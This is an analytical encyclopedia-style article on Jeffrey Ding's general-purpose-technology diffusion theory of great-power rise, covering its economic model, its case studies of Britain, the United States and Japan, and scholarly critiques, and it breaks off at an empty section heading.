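# Jeffrey Ding's theory of technology diffusion and the rise of great powers

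## General-purpose technologies and the leading-sector view that Ding disputes

Jeffrey Ding is a political scientist at George Washington University who studies how technology affects competition between great powers. His theory of general-purpose technology (GPT) diffusion seeks to explain why economic leadership passes from one country to another. He argues that leadership goes to the country that spreads a GPT, such as the steam engine, electricity or the computer, most widely through its own economy, and that inventing it first matters much less. The abbreviation is unrelated to the "GPT" in ChatGPT.

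Ding first set out the theory at length in his Oxford doctoral thesis, *The Rise and Fall of Great Technologies and Powers* (2021). In 2024 he published a shorter version in *International Studies Quarterly* and a book, *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, which adds statistical tests. According to Ding's publication list, *Research*, the book won the 2025 Lepgold Book Prize for the best book in international relations.

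### From growth rates to great powers

Ding takes his question from the historian Paul Kennedy. In *The Rise and Fall of the Great Powers* (1987), Kennedy described how technological change makes some economies grow faster than others, which shifts the economic balance between states and, gradually, the political and military balance. Ding studies the first step, how a burst of new technology makes one great power's economy outgrow another's. Most scholars of power transitions had instead asked whether shifts in the balance of power lead to war.

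For Ding, an economic power transition happens when one great power grows faster than its rivals for a long period and becomes the economic leader. He measures this mainly by productivity, the output an economy gets from its labour and other resources, because productivity determines long-run growth. He finds other measures too narrow. A country's trade balance in advanced industries and its share of the world's top firms cover only a small part of the economy, and a count of new inventions doesn't show whether anyone used them.

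Ding compares only countries with large economies, because productivity alone would give odd results. Before the First World War, Australia led the world in output per hour worked, but in 1870 it had 1.6 million people, about 4 per cent of the American population. Size alone is not enough either, because China had the largest total output during the first industrial revolution, but most of it went to supporting a large and poor population.

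This definition is somewhat strained. In Drezner, Wei and colleagues (2025), *Jeffrey Ding’s Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, a roundtable of reviews, the political scientist David Kang objects that Japan, one of Ding's cases, had too few people ever to match the American economy. Ding answers that the size and efficiency of the economy are what matter, and that in the early 1990s Japan reached about 85 per cent of American output per person and 71 per cent of total American output. Those figures make Japan a serious rival, but they do not answer Kang's objection, because with about half the population Japan could have passed the United States in productivity and still had the smaller economy. Ding could call that a transition. It is less clear that Kennedy would have, since he held that the side with the greatest material resources won great-power wars.

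### What makes a technology general-purpose

Ding took the concept of a GPT from economics, mainly from *General Purpose Technologies* (1992), a working paper by Bresnahan and Trajtenberg that appeared in the *Journal of Econometrics* in 1995. They gave such a technology three features.

A general-purpose technology (GPT) has three features. The first is scope for improvement, meaning that engineers can keep improving it for decades. The second is pervasiveness, meaning that a large part of the economy uses it. Following later economists, Ding also requires that its uses vary. Screws fail this test because they do the same job in nearly every industry. The third feature, complementary innovation, matters most to Ding's theory. Users of a GPT have to invent things of their own before they benefit much from it. A factory owner who replaced a steam engine with an electric motor and changed nothing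 else saved very little energy. The large gains came when engineers gave each machine its own motor and redesigned the plant to take advantage of this.

Ding suspects that only the last two features are basic. A GPT could in principle arrive fully developed, but in practice it keeps improving because so many different users make demands on it.

These features are easier to recognise afterwards than in advance. Daniel Drezner, a political scientist whom Ding cites as holding the rival view, complains in the roundtable that the concept is of little help to policymakers without some way to identify a GPT beforehand. That is a fair objection to forecasts based on the theory, but a weaker one to a historical argument about steam or electricity, where the pattern of use is on record.

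### Why everyone invests too little

Bresnahan and Trajtenberg modeled the third feature. One sector produces the GPT, and many other industries, called application sectors, buy it and build on it. The producer chooses the technology's quality, *z*, and its price, *w*. Each application sector *a* chooses the level of its own technology, *T*ₐ, which can be read as how far it has gone in designing products and methods around the GPT.

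Let Πᵃ be what the sector earns before it pays for its own research, and Cᵃ the cost of that research. The sector chooses *T*ₐ to maximise

Πᵃ(*w*, *z*, *T*ₐ) − Cᵃ(*T*ₐ).

The producer sells a quantity Xᵃ to each sector, at a cost of *c* per unit, and pays Cᵍ to reach quality *z*. It maximises

(*w* − *c*) × Σ Xᵃ(*w*, *z*, *T*ₐ) − Cᵍ(*z*),

where the sum runs over all application sectors.

The central assumption is that innovation in a general-purpose technology (GPT) and innovation in the sectors that use it reinforce each other. Improving the GPT's quality, *z*, raises what a sector gains from improving its own technology, *T*ₐ (formally, ∂²Πᵃ/∂*z*∂*T*ₐ ≥ 0). A sector with better technology then buys more of the GPT, which makes improving *z* more profitable.

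Each sector and the producer now choose separately, taking the others' choices as given. A sector raises *T*ₐ until the last step earns it exactly what the step costs. Going slightly further would leave the sector almost no worse off and would earn the producer *w* − *c* on every extra unit sold, but the sector has no reason to count that gain. Likewise, the producer stops improving *z* when the last improvement just pays for itself in sales, although users would still benefit from more, because the price they pay does not include the whole value of a better technology. This is the vertical externality: the producer and its users each benefit from the other's improvements without paying for them, which leaves both *z* and *T*ₐ too low.

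There is also a horizontal externality among the industries that use the GPT. When one industry adapts, it enlarges the market for the GPT and gives the producer a reason to improve it, so every other industry gets a better technology. The industry that adapted first also ignores this benefit to the others.

A small example with invented numbers shows the size of the problem. An engine maker supplies cotton mills and mines. An industry that has adapted its methods to level *T* gets *T* × (7 + *z*) of value from its engines, where *z* is the improvement over the existing engine. It keeps half of that value and pays the other half to the engine maker. This fixed split is a simplification, since the producer sets the price in the original model. Adapting costs an industry *T*², and improving the engine costs *z*².

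Left to itself, each industry does best at *T* = (7 + *z*)/4, and the engine maker does best when *z* is a quarter of the two industries' *T* added together. Both rules hold at once only when *T* = 2 and *z* = 1. A planner who counted all the value, whoever received it, would choose much more of everything:

| | Separate choices | Joint plan |
|---|---|---|
| Engine improvement, *z* | 1 | 7 |
| Adaptation in mills, *T* | 2 | 7 |
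| Adaptation in mines, *T* | 2 | 7 |
| Total value | 32 | 196 |
| Total cost | 9 | 147 |
| Net gain | 23 | 49 |

Suppose the mills, starting from the separate choices, consider moving from 2 to 3. The value they create would rise from 16 to 24, and they would keep 4 of the increase, but their costs would rise by 5. They therefore stay at 2, even though the move would have earned the engine maker 4 and left the two together 3 better off. If the mills had moved anyway, the engine maker would have gained by raising *z* from 1 to 1.25, and the mines would have earned an extra 0.25 without doing anything.

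Producers and users can solve this problem by coordinating, if they have a reliable way to learn what the others are about to do. Ding builds on this argument by pointing to organizations, such as industry standards bodies, that carry information between the makers of a general-purpose technology and the industries that apply it, and above all to the training of engineers.

But the model has no countries. *Diffusion of General Purpose Technologies* (Helpman and Trajtenberg, 1996), the work that followed it most closely, also covers only a single economy. In it, sectors adopt a GPT one after another, producing a series of two-phase cycles that ends in a spell of sustained growth. Ding himself adds the comparison between nations, and the algebra does not show whether that step is sound. If engines cross borders freely, *z* is much the same for every advanced country and countries differ in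 how far their industries have adapted, which favours Ding. Leading-sector theory assumes instead that the producer can charge foreigners a price far above cost, so that a good part of the gain goes to the producer's country.

### Leading sectors and the early monopoly

The idea of a leading sector comes from the economic historian Walt Rostow, who observed in *The Stages of Economic Growth* (1959) that industries tend to grow fastest when they are young and then slow down. At any time, a few young industries are expanding much faster than the rest, and they keep the whole economy growing, both through their own growth and through their effects on other industries. As they slow, new ones have to take over. Cotton textiles came first, then railways with coal and iron, then steel, chemicals and electricity, and later the automobile.

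The idea that a country must monopolise a leading sector did not come from Rostow. He was explaining how a society industrialises, and in his account several countries could have the same leading sector. Cotton was the leading sector in both Britain and New England, and railways were in the United States, France, Germany, Canada and Russia. He defined economic maturity as the point at which a society has applied modern technology to the bulk of its resources, which is close to what Ding means by diffusion.

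Ding traces it to the product cycle, a model of what happens to a new product between its launch and the arrival of imitators. The economist Raymond Vernon gave the classic statement in *International Investment and International Trade in the Product Cycle* (1966). He wanted to explain why American firms so often made new products first and why production later moved abroad. American consumers were rich and American labour was expensive, so firms close to that market were the first to see a demand for products such as the home washing machine or the fork-lift truck. They paid for development in the hope of "some kind of monopoly windfall for the early starter". At first the design was unsettled and buyers cared little about small differences in price, so the makers stayed near their customers. As the design settled, cost began to matter. Demand grew in other rich countries, and once it was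 cheaper to produce there than to ship from America, firms built factories there. In the end, production of a fully standardised product might move to poorer countries with low wages. Vernon's best example of this last stage was standardised textiles, the industry with which Rostow's sequence begins.

Vernon limited his claim to products that save labour or appeal to people with high incomes, and wrote that it did not cover industrial innovation in general. Scholars of international relations applied the same pattern to whole countries. Robert Gilpin wrote of innovations that cluster in particular times and places. George Modelski and William Thompson held that one national economy dominates a leading sector while that sector is growing fast, and takes most of the immediate profits. Thompson added that the stimulus to growth may well be greatest early on, when the sector is expanding most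 rapidly. On this view, rivals then learn to make the same things, profits fade, and the leader loses its place to another country unless it also captures the next sector. The standard illustrations are Britain's lead in cotton and Germany's in synthetic dyes, where German firms made about 90 per cent of the world's supply by 1914.

In UCLA Burkle Center's October 2024 talk, *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, Ding said that the leading-sector view treats a nation like a firm with a new smartphone, which has a short time to profit before competitors release their own. The comparison is a little unkind, but a great power, unlike a firm with one successful product, cannot live off a single profitable industry unless the benefits reach the rest of the economy. Some leading-sector scholars, including Drezner and Thompson, do write about such spillovers, which brings them closer to Ding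 than the labels suggest. Another difficulty is Vernon's opening assumption that firms in all the advanced countries have equal access to scientific knowledge, which is very similar to what Ding believes. If Ding is right that these firms can quickly copy or license what others invent, the early monopoly will be short, and it is harder to see how it could decide a contest that lasts for decades.

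The evidence for the older theory is mostly correlation. Thompson matched the output of leading sectors, including civilian jet airframes from 1950 to 1990, to the growth rates of the leading economies. This comparison does not establish whether the new industry's profits drove the growth or whether both had a wider cause. Drezner wrote in 2001 that great powers had become hegemons through "a near-monopoly on innovation in leading sectors". In the roundtable, he says he is now persuaded by Ding's argument that scholars paid these sectors too much attention and GPTs too little.

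The two theories' lists of technologies overlap, so the lists alone cannot settle which theory is right. Electricity is on both. Cotton textiles and automobiles were leading sectors but not GPTs, while Ding counts machine tools in the mid-nineteenth century as a GPT but not a leading sector. Distinguishing between the theories requires looking at when the growth came and how many industries it came from.

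## How the spread of a technology is supposed to produce economic leadership

Ding's causal chain starts with a new general-purpose technology (GPT) that several advanced countries can obtain. Some of these countries have schools, training schemes and professional bodies that produce many engineers who can apply it. In those countries, one industry after another adopts the technology and reorganises its work around it. Productivity rises across much of the economy, and after some decades one country has pulled ahead of its rivals.

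The theory assumes that technology mattered to a country's rise. In an interview with ECIPE (2025), a think tank in Brussels, Ding said that his book does not offer an overall explanation of why Britain became a great power. It examines how technology enabled Britain to lead, if technology drove its rise. Someone who credits coal or empire instead is disputing his premise, and the theory does not settle that dispute.

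### Equal access, unequal use

Electricity illustrates the early steps. The United States, Germany, Britain and France all built their first central power stations between 1882 and 1884, and their first three-phase power systems, the basis of modern grids, between 1891 and 1899. Ding concludes that no country could keep the technology to itself. Yet by 1900 the United States had ten times as many miles of electric tramway as Germany, which came second, and by 1913 it had more than twice Germany's capacity for generating alternating current. Part of the gap reflects size, since the United States had nearly 50 percent more people than Germany, but it still led in generating capacity per person.

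Ding uses "diffusion" to mean the spread of a technology inside a country's own economy, and he counts only successful use. If a factory buys motors but gains nothing from them, the purchase doesn't count. This makes diffusion harder to measure than invention, which can usually be traced to a date and a patent. In the roundtable by Drezner and colleagues, the historian Victor Seow asks whose figures are used to determine what counts as success, since technical systems often look more coherent from a distance than they are in practice.

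Inventing a technology can also help a country to spread it. Ding cites the historians Fox and Guagnini, who found that countries with leading electrical firms adopted electric power more easily because practical experience at those firms connected with work in academic laboratories. Ding responds that a lead in invention separates advanced countries from those trying to catch up, but that long-run growth among the advanced countries depends more on imitation. This holds only while the contenders are roughly equal as inventors. If one were far ahead and the others could not copy or license its work, they would not share access to the technology, which is the first step in the theory.

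### Where the two theories part

Ding contrasts his theory with leading-sector theory on three dimensions, and each theory also favours different institutions.

| | Leading-sector theory | GPT diffusion theory |
|---|---|---|
| When the largest gains come | Early, while the new industry is growing fastest | Late, after decades of adaptation |
| What gives a country its advantage | A monopoly on invention, and the profits from it | Wider use of the technology than its rivals achieve |
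| How many industries contribute | A few new ones | Many, old and new |
| Which institutions help most | Research laboratories and universities that train top scientists | Training for large numbers of ordinary engineers, and bodies that spread common methods |

Ding disagrees most sharply with leading-sector theory about imitation. In that theory, imitation ends the pioneer's profits, but Ding thinks the large productivity gains arrive during this process, as the technology becomes routine.

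The two mechanisms can still operate at the same time. A country may earn monopoly profits by selling electrical equipment abroad while its own factories electrify faster than anyone else's. Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen, political scientists at the University of California, Irvine, point out in the roundtable that early monopolists may also be more likely to spread a GPT widely. When a country has both advantages, it is hard to tell from its success which one mattered. Cases with only one of the advantages are more informative, and Wei and Solingen credit Ding with finding one in Japan.

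A few important inventions fit neither account well. The cotton gin and the Haber-Bosch process, which makes ammonia for fertiliser, each had a single use but changed whole economies. Ding replies that such inventions need little adaptation, so advanced countries should all gain about equally from them. His argument fits the cotton gin better than Haber-Bosch, which needed high-pressure equipment that few firms could build at first.

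### Electricity's forty-year delay

The first dynamo suitable for industry appeared in the 1870s, but electricity did little for the overall productivity of American manufacturing until after 1914. The reason was the layout of factories. In the early 1880s most had a single steam engine or water wheel that turned long shafts, and belts connected the shafts to the machines. *Historical perspective on the value of electricity in American manufacturing* divides the change to electric motors into three stages. Factory owners first replaced the engine with a large electric motor but kept the shafts. Next they arranged the machines in groups, each with a shorter shaft and its own motor. Finally they removed the shafts and gave every machine its own motor.

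The first stage saved little, because all the shafting had to turn however few machines were in use. Driving machines in groups reduced that waste. The large gains came with individual motors, which let managers arrange machines in the order work passed through them and extend a plant without rehanging its shafts. The switch to individual motors took about thirty years and became widespread only in the 1920s. Toolmakers had to build machines that suited electric motors, and large utilities had to make cheap power widely available. Meanwhile, engineers debated in their technical associations whether individual motors were better than group drive.

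Electric motors accounted for less than 5 per cent of the horsepower installed in American manufacturing in 1899, 25 per cent in 1909 and 55 per cent in 1919. By 1930 electricity provided 80 per cent of manufacturing power, according to *Gains from factory electrification* (2025).

For the effect on growth, Ding relies on the economic historian Nicholas Crafts, who estimated that electricity added 0.56 percentage points a year to the growth of American output per person between 1899 and 1929. For the 1920s, Crafts put the contribution at 0.98 points a year, nearly half of all growth in that decade. But most of the 1920s figure consists of indirect benefits, such as savings in capital and what firms learned from one another's experience. Without them, his estimate falls to about 0.3 points. The evidence for a late surge therefore depends heavily on the estimate of these benefits, which are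 the hardest part to measure.

The economist Sergio Petralia arrived at a similar date using a different method. He compared American counties and found no significant effect of electrical technology on their growth before 1914. But he measured adoption by the number of electrical patents, which is awkward evidence for Ding's theory because it separates invention from use.

Electric transmission and finance were in short supply, as well as engineers. *Gains from factory electrification* follows factories in North Carolina between 1905 and 1926. Those that electrified raised their productivity and output relative to those that did not, and the reward for skill also rose, which fits Ding's emphasis on training. But factories near hydroelectric plants were more likely to electrify, and the delays elsewhere point to the need for better transmission and better access to finance. David and Wright,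 in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, also reject a purely technological explanation of the 1920s productivity surge, giving weight to new management methods and the decade's economic conditions.

Electricity is a clear example of the delay, but it came too late to explain how the United States overtook Britain. Ding accepts this and credits the earlier spread of machine tools.

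### What the skill infrastructure does

Ding argues that some countries spread a GPT faster than others because of differences in their GPT skill infrastructure. This is the education, training and professional bodies that widen the pool of engineers able to apply a particular GPT and that standardise good practice. He sets aside secure property rights and basic infrastructure as explanations because all the leading economies have them.

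This infrastructure eases a shortage of human capital, meaning people with the right skills. Someone has to fit a new machine to the work of a particular mill or refinery, maintain it, and alter it as conditions change, and there are too few inventors to do this across a whole economy. During the first industrial revolution, France struggled to absorb new machinery because it lacked Britain's mechanical engineering talent.

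It also helps the makers and users of a GPT coordinate. In Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's model, both invest too little because neither counts the benefit to the other. Engineers who have learned the same methods can carry a solution from one industry to another and tell the makers what users need. Common standards have a similar effect, but a single firm has little reason to pay for them when most of the benefit goes to others. A professional association can develop them for the whole industry.

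Ding describes skill infrastructure both as one of many influences on diffusion and as a useful indicator of the others, such as standards bodies. If engineers cause diffusion, a country can speed it up by training more of them, but this may achieve little if a large engineering profession is mainly a sign that universities and firms already work well together.

### German chemists and American chemical engineers

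By 1890 Germany had twice as many academic chemists as Britain, and its universities produced about two thirds of the world's chemical research. Germany dominated synthetic dyes, while the United States still had only seven dye makers in 1914. Leading-sector scholars treat this as an important reason for Germany's rise.

Ding looks instead at the industries that used chemical processes, such as glass, ceramics, food, metals and oil refining. Industrial chemists had studied each product more or less separately. American engineers broke production down into basic steps that many industries share, such as condensing and crystallising. They called these steps unit operations, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) built its teaching around them. An engineer who understood crystallising could now apply that knowledge to many products, and chemical engineering became a discipline of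 its own.

Germany was slower to make this change. Its firms kept chemists and mechanical engineers apart, and chemical engineering did not become a distinct university subject there until after the Second World War. Firms had to train people themselves. As a result, they were more secretive and separately solved many of the same problems.

Britain is a harder case for Ding because between the wars it had more accredited chemical engineers per capita than the United States, yet unit operations spread less widely there. Ding blames weak links between British universities and industry. If he is right, the number of engineers is a poor measure of skill infrastructure unless one also knows how they worked with firms.

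Ding also cites the growth of the German chemical industry as evidence against the idea that a leading sector contributes most when it is young. He calculates that output grew 2.4 times between 1895 and 1913, 1.5 times between 1913 and 1935, and 2.6 times between 1935 and 1951. Growth slowed in the middle period, as leading-sector theory would predict, and although the last figure seems to contradict the theory, that period includes rearmament and war. The comparison of institutions is more convincing, but the wider benefits of chemical engineering came after the United States had overtaken Britain, so Ding treats the example as a secondary test.

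### Recognising a GPT in advance

Economists do not agree on which technologies are GPTs. Ding cites a review of eleven studies that together named 26 innovations. Only steam, electricity and information technology appeared in all eleven. Leading-sector scholars also disagree. In the five texts that Ding compared, they named 15 leading sectors and agreed on two, cotton textiles and chemicals.

Ding begins with technologies that most studies accept as general-purpose technologies (GPTs), then tests the disputed ones against the defining features of a GPT. He excludes the automobile because its uses are not varied enough, and lasers and X-rays because, despite having several uses, they do not prompt enough further invention across the economy. He also checks his choices against patent data. These steps make it harder to pick whichever technology suits the theory, but some freedom remains because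 several GPTs may be spreading at once, each with a delay of decades. If one does not fit the date of a power transition, another may. A fair test therefore requires fixing the list of candidates before looking at the dates.

Forecasting is harder still, so Drezner doubts the concept can guide policy. He adds that different technologies probably need different institutions. A country that prepared its workforce for AI might have made the wrong choice if green technology turned out to be more widely used.

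Ding answers that researchers can now look for early signs of a general-purpose technology (GPT). Petralia scores each class of technology by how fast its patenting is growing, how widely its vocabulary appears in patents from other fields, and how often it occurs in the same patents as other technologies. Using patents from 2005 to 2010, he found that image analysis, a field close to recent advances in AI, ranked near the top. The economists Avi Goldfarb, Bledi Taska and Florenta Teodoridis used online job advertisements and found that machine learning and related data-science technologies were relatively likely to be a GPT.

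Such measures can shorten the list of candidate technologies, which partly answers Drezner, but they are less useful for choosing one from that list. Petralia's ranking put television first, and its top ten contained as many electrical and electronic classes as computing and communications ones. Ding concedes that if he had been writing in 2000, he might well have chosen nanotechnology, which the US government backed lavishly and which has since disappointed many of its admirers.

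### Judging institutions before the results are in

Wei and Solingen also want Ding to say beforehand which kinds of skill infrastructure will work, rather than infer that a country's institutions were effective because the technology spread. They suggest that a fuller theory would explain what leads universities to reform their courses, how universities keep skilled teachers, and how they coordinate with industry.

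Ding replies that the form of these institutions changes while their function stays the same. Mechanics' institutes held evening lectures during the first industrial revolution, and universities later awarded degrees in computer science, but both broadened the engineering knowledge that a GPT required. He admits that he does not specify which designs are effective, which leaves room for circular reasoning. For example, a simple count of chemical engineers between the wars would have favoured Britain, and the British engineers' weak links with industry enter the explanation once we know that Britain lagged. Those weak links may well be the right explanation, but a convincing test would measure such links before the outcome.

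Ding cites the economists Maloney and Caicedo, who counted engineers in American counties in 1880 and found that counties with more of them were more industrialised decades later. Engineers had a stronger effect on income than on patenting, which suggests that they mattered more for using technology than for inventing it. But the study compares counties within one country, and Ding's theory is about differences between countries.

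### The missing politics

Drezner's broadest criticism is that the theory is "devoid of politics". In it, governments face no trade-offs, even though the spread of a general-purpose technology creates winners and losers. For example, electrification in the North Carolina factories raised average wages but reduced labour's share of income. Wei and Solingen add that governments sometimes block diffusion deliberately, and cite efforts by the Trump administration and Congress to hold back renewable energy.

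Ding offers a partial answer. The benefits of spreading a general-purpose technology go to many scattered groups, while a policy that favours one leading sector has fewer winners, who are presumably easier to organise. He suggests that decentralised systems of science and technology may cope better, because they can respond to changing demand for engineers and support many uses of a technology at once.

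This may explain why governments neglect diffusion, but not why some neglect it less than others. Decentralisation is also a doubtful way to tell the two theories apart. Drezner argued in 2001 that continued leadership in leading sectors required a decentralised state. If decentralisation helps with both invention and diffusion, its presence in a successful country supports neither theory over the other.

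Other scholars emphasize political causes. Vernon Ruttan argued that war, or the threat of a major war, was necessary for the development of GPTs. Mark Taylor argued that countries innovate more when foreign threats outweigh their domestic rivalries. Ding objects that a threat may explain why a government acts, but not why it chooses institutions that suit a particular technology. He also notes that much of the structure of Germany's vocational training system survived defeat in two world wars and several changes of regime.

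Drezner argues that if power transitions begin decades before anyone can see them, even far-sighted politicians have little incentive to prepare. Ding cites the workforce programmes in the American CHIPS and Science Act as the right kind of long-term investment, provided the government carries them out in full. He says his job was to explain how technology changes the balance of power, and he otherwise leaves it to policymakers to act on that explanation.

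## Tests against three industrial revolutions and cross-country data

Ding tests the theory mainly on three historical cases. Britain rose to economic leadership between 1780 and 1840, and the United States overtook it between 1870 and 1914. Japan seemed about to overtake the United States in the late twentieth century, but never did.

### Two rises and one that stalled

Ding calls Britain and the United States "typical" cases because each involved both a technological revolution and a change of economic leader. He calls Japan a "deviant" case because a technological revolution occurred without a change of leader. He leaves out earlier transitions, such as the Dutch Republic's overtaking of Portugal, because no comparable burst of new technology preceded them. He also considered the Soviet Union, but it led in none of the industries or technologies central to either theory, so its failure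 isn't evidence for one theory over the other.

All three cases should favor leading-sector theory. Each began with breakthroughs that created fast-growing industries, and the theory's proponents often use them as examples, so its failure to explain them would count heavily against it. Ding uses process tracing, which means following one sequence of events closely and checking whether each step happened when and where a theory predicts. He applies it to each point on which the two theories differ, from the timing of growth to the kind of training that mattered.

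Ding picked his cases by their outcome, which would be a serious mistake if he were studying how often technological revolutions change the leading power. He replies that he wants to know how the change happened in the cases where it did. That defence is reasonable, but it means his cases cannot show how often a country spreads a general-purpose technology more widely than its rivals and still fails to take the lead.

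### American machine tools and German dyes

Ding first shows that the United States took the lead in the decades before 1914. Many accounts of this period concentrate instead on Germany's challenge to Britain.

| Britain = 100 | United States | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Labour productivity, about 1870 | 89.8 | 59.5 |
| Labour productivity, about 1890 | 94.1 | 60.5 |
| Labour productivity, about 1910 | 117.7 | 75.5 |
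| Industrialisation per person, 1913 | 110 | 74 |

By 1913 Germany's economy had become about 14 per cent larger than Britain's and its industrial workers more productive, but its productivity across the whole economy was still well below Britain's. The American lead is less certain on total factor productivity, which also accounts for capital. By that measure the United States was still at little more than 90 per cent of the British level around 1910 and moved ahead only by 1920, though Ding cautions that the figures for capital are unreliable.

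He credits the American rise to machine tools, the power-driven machines that cut and shape metal. In the 1830s and 1840s, American workshops increasingly arranged single-purpose tools in sequence, so that a part passed from one to the next. The parts were so similar that workers could assemble them with little hand filing. Perfect interchangeability took much longer, but rough uniformity made mass production possible.

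Makers of very different goods faced the same problems in working metal. The economic historian Nathan Rosenberg, whose work Ding draws on, described how toolmakers carried solutions from one industry to another. Brown & Sharpe, a Rhode Island firm, designed its universal milling machine in the 1860s to cut the grooves in drill bits, and other manufacturers soon used it to make locks, instruments and sewing machines.

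The United States used machinery more widely than its rivals, although it did not build the most advanced machines. By 1907, according to Ding, American industry used machines more than twice as intensively as British or German industry. This is his most direct evidence of a lead in diffusion, but it doesn't establish the cause. The economic historian H. J. Habakkuk argued in 1962 that American factory owners had a stronger reason to buy machines because labour was expensive and natural resources were cheap. This explanation requires no advantage in training engineers. Ding mentions natural resources among the common explanations of the American rise but sets them aside because he is comparing theories of how technology produced it. Habakkuk's argument is also a theory of how technology spread, so Ding should have tested it.

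Ding supports his claim that growth was broad with an estimate that the "great inventions", such as electricity and the internal combustion engine, accounted for 29 per cent of American productivity growth between 1899 and 1909. The remaining 71 per cent is hard to reconcile with a theory in which a few new industries drive economic growth, but it need not have come from machine tools. Railways, a large national market and better management could all have raised productivity in many industries at once.

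The productivity figures pose another problem for Ding's theory. He notes that American manufacturing already had higher labour productivity than British manufacturing in the early nineteenth century, so the change after 1870 was in the relative productivity of the whole economy. The economic historian Stephen Broadberry, whose figures Ding uses, argued in *How Did the United States and Germany Overtake Britain?* (1998) that both countries gained on Britain mainly by moving workers out of agriculture and by improving services. Machine tools may have contributed, since American factories used them to make reapers for farms and typewriters for offices. Ding would need to show that this contribution was large, but his evidence on machine tools is mostly about manufacturing.

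The evidence on training fits his account better. In 1862 Congress passed the Morrill Act, which gave states land to finance colleges that taught agriculture and engineering. The United States had 6 engineering schools in 1862 and 126 by 1917. Technical high schools also increased the supply of mechanics, and machine-tool makers formed a national association in 1902. Germany's machine industry, by contrast, had no national movement for common standards until after the First World War began. Some of the 126 schools opened too late to affect the transition, but the expansion was under way well before it.

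Germany had the strengths most important in leading-sector theory, including dominance in synthetic dyes and the world's leading university chemistry. But it did not match Britain's overall productivity, while the United States, which was much weaker in dyes and academic chemistry, overtook Britain. Leading-sector scholars can reply that Germany started far behind and closed much of the gap, but they would still need another explanation for the American rise. Drezner's 2001 study of technological leadership, for example, covered only Germany in this period.

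One of the two theories that compete with Ding's here credits external threats. The American military did subsidise early work on interchangeable parts, which it wanted for firearms. Ding points out that small arms always made up less than 0.3 per cent of American industry's value added between 1850 and 1940. That is a weak reply, because a technology can begin in a tiny industry. His better evidence comes from the historian David Hounshell, who found that sewing-machine makers and similar firms owed more to clockmakers than to gunmakers. The United States also faced fewer foreign threats than Britain or Germany did.

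The other rival theory, varieties of capitalism, explains national strengths by how firms, workers and investors deal with one another. Applied to the United States, it attributes the country's strengths to giant corporations that could afford mass production. But mass producers accounted for only 10 to 20 per cent of manufacturing's contribution to productivity growth, and a third of the fifty largest plants made custom and specialty goods. Ding's case is stronger on this point because machine tools spread through firms of many sizes.

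### British mechanics

Cotton was the most prominent industry of the first industrial revolution. The growth of its output peaked in the 1780s, which Ding argues was too early to explain British leadership, because Britain pulled ahead of its rivals only in the nineteenth century. Iron machinery spread more slowly but reached many more industries. According to a review published by the IMF (2024), Ding's view is that mechanisation and the factory system drove Britain's rise, rather than the cotton and iron industries.

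Britain banned the export of most machinery from 1780 to 1825 to keep its inventions to itself, but smugglers shipped machines out in parts, and skilled workers emigrated even to countries at war with Britain. The practical knowledge needed to install, repair and improve a machine spread less easily, and foreign firms usually had to hire British mechanics to get it.

The economists Ralf Meisenzahl and Joel Mokyr collected biographies of 759 British mechanics and engineers, many of whom adapted and improved other people's inventions. Ding uses this research to argue that Britain's advantage lay in the number of such people. The biographies show how much these people contributed, but the sample includes only people who worked in Britain, so it can't show that France had fewer.

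Ding bases that comparison on institutions. By the middle of the nineteenth century Britain had 1,020 associations that spread technical knowledge, with about 200,000 members. France had better higher education, but until the mid-1830s only a third of graduates of its elite engineering school, the École polytechnique, went into private business. England had just two universities until 1826, Oxford and Cambridge, and they mattered little. Of 498 applied scientists and engineers born between 1700 and 1850, 50 had studied at either, and 329 had not attended any university.

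Many of the associations appeared in the 1820s or later, when British industry was already well advanced, so they may have been partly a result of its success. Ding himself writes that Britain had too few skilled workers when demand for them first rose. Historians also disagree about France, whose middle-level technical schools had produced about 40 per cent of its trained engineers and technicians by the 1860s.

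War might have helped Britain too. In 1805 the government's military demand absorbed 17 per cent of the country's iron output and encouraged improvements in ironmaking. Ding answers that the wars also took workers from civilian industry and interrupted trade, and that France was fighting in the same wars, so any benefit should have been similar on both sides. His last point assumes too much, because a war can help one country's industry and ruin another's. Britain's variety of capitalism is another possible explanation, but Ding doubts that Britain was yet a liberal market economy in the modern sense. The Netherlands also had an open economy, yet it failed to adapt to the new technologies.

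### Whether the dates choose the technology

Ding argues that steam and electricity spread too slowly to explain the changes of leader in their periods. He instead credits iron machinery in Britain and machine tools in the United States, which economists less consistently count as GPTs.

Ding seems to have chosen the technology to fit the date. If steam had spread thirty years earlier, it would presumably have been his main evidence. He can answer that long delays are part of the theory, so a GPT invented during a transition should spread too late to cause it. He also applies the same timing test to the rival explanation, rejecting cotton because it peaked too soon. American machine tools pass the test fairly well, with specialisation in the 1830s and 1840s and wide use by the end of the century.

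But the test depends on the date of the transition, which in the American case varies with the measure used. The transition came around 1900 if measured by GDP per head, before most factories had electric motors, but between 1910 and 1920 if measured by total factor productivity. By 1919, electric motors supplied more than half of the power in American manufacturing. Electricity's largest gains came later, in the 1920s, so the evidence still supports Ding's choice of machine tools, though less strongly than the earlier date suggests.

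### Why Japan fell short

Japan is Ding's best evidence against leading-sector theory. Its new industries grew faster than their American counterparts between 1960 and 1990, and by the late 1980s its firms made most of the world's memory chips. In a 1990 poll, 58 per cent of Americans thought Japan's economic power was a greater threat to their security than the Soviet Union's military power. If dominance in leading sectors were enough to make a country the leading economic power, Japan should have overtaken the United States.

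Ding argues that Japan fell short because its other industries were slow to adopt the computer. The gap with the United States in computer use widened in the 1990s, and services in particular changed too little. American universities had trained a broader base of software engineers and computer scientists, who could adapt the technology to banks, shops and offices. Japan's total factor productivity grew by 2.4 per cent a year between 1983 and 1991, but by 0.2 per cent a year from 1991 to 2000.

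A collapse that steep probably had other causes. Slow adoption of computers can explain why Japan missed the American productivity boom of the late 1990s, but it explains less well why Japan's growth almost stopped. Share and land prices crashed at the start of the decade, leaving banks with bad loans, and many banks kept unproductive firms in business.

The Japanese case shows that dominance in leading sectors isn't sufficient for a country's rise. It is much weaker evidence that diffusion causes a rise, as Ding acknowledges in a footnote, because a country can fail to overtake the leader for many reasons.

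### Kang's case for population

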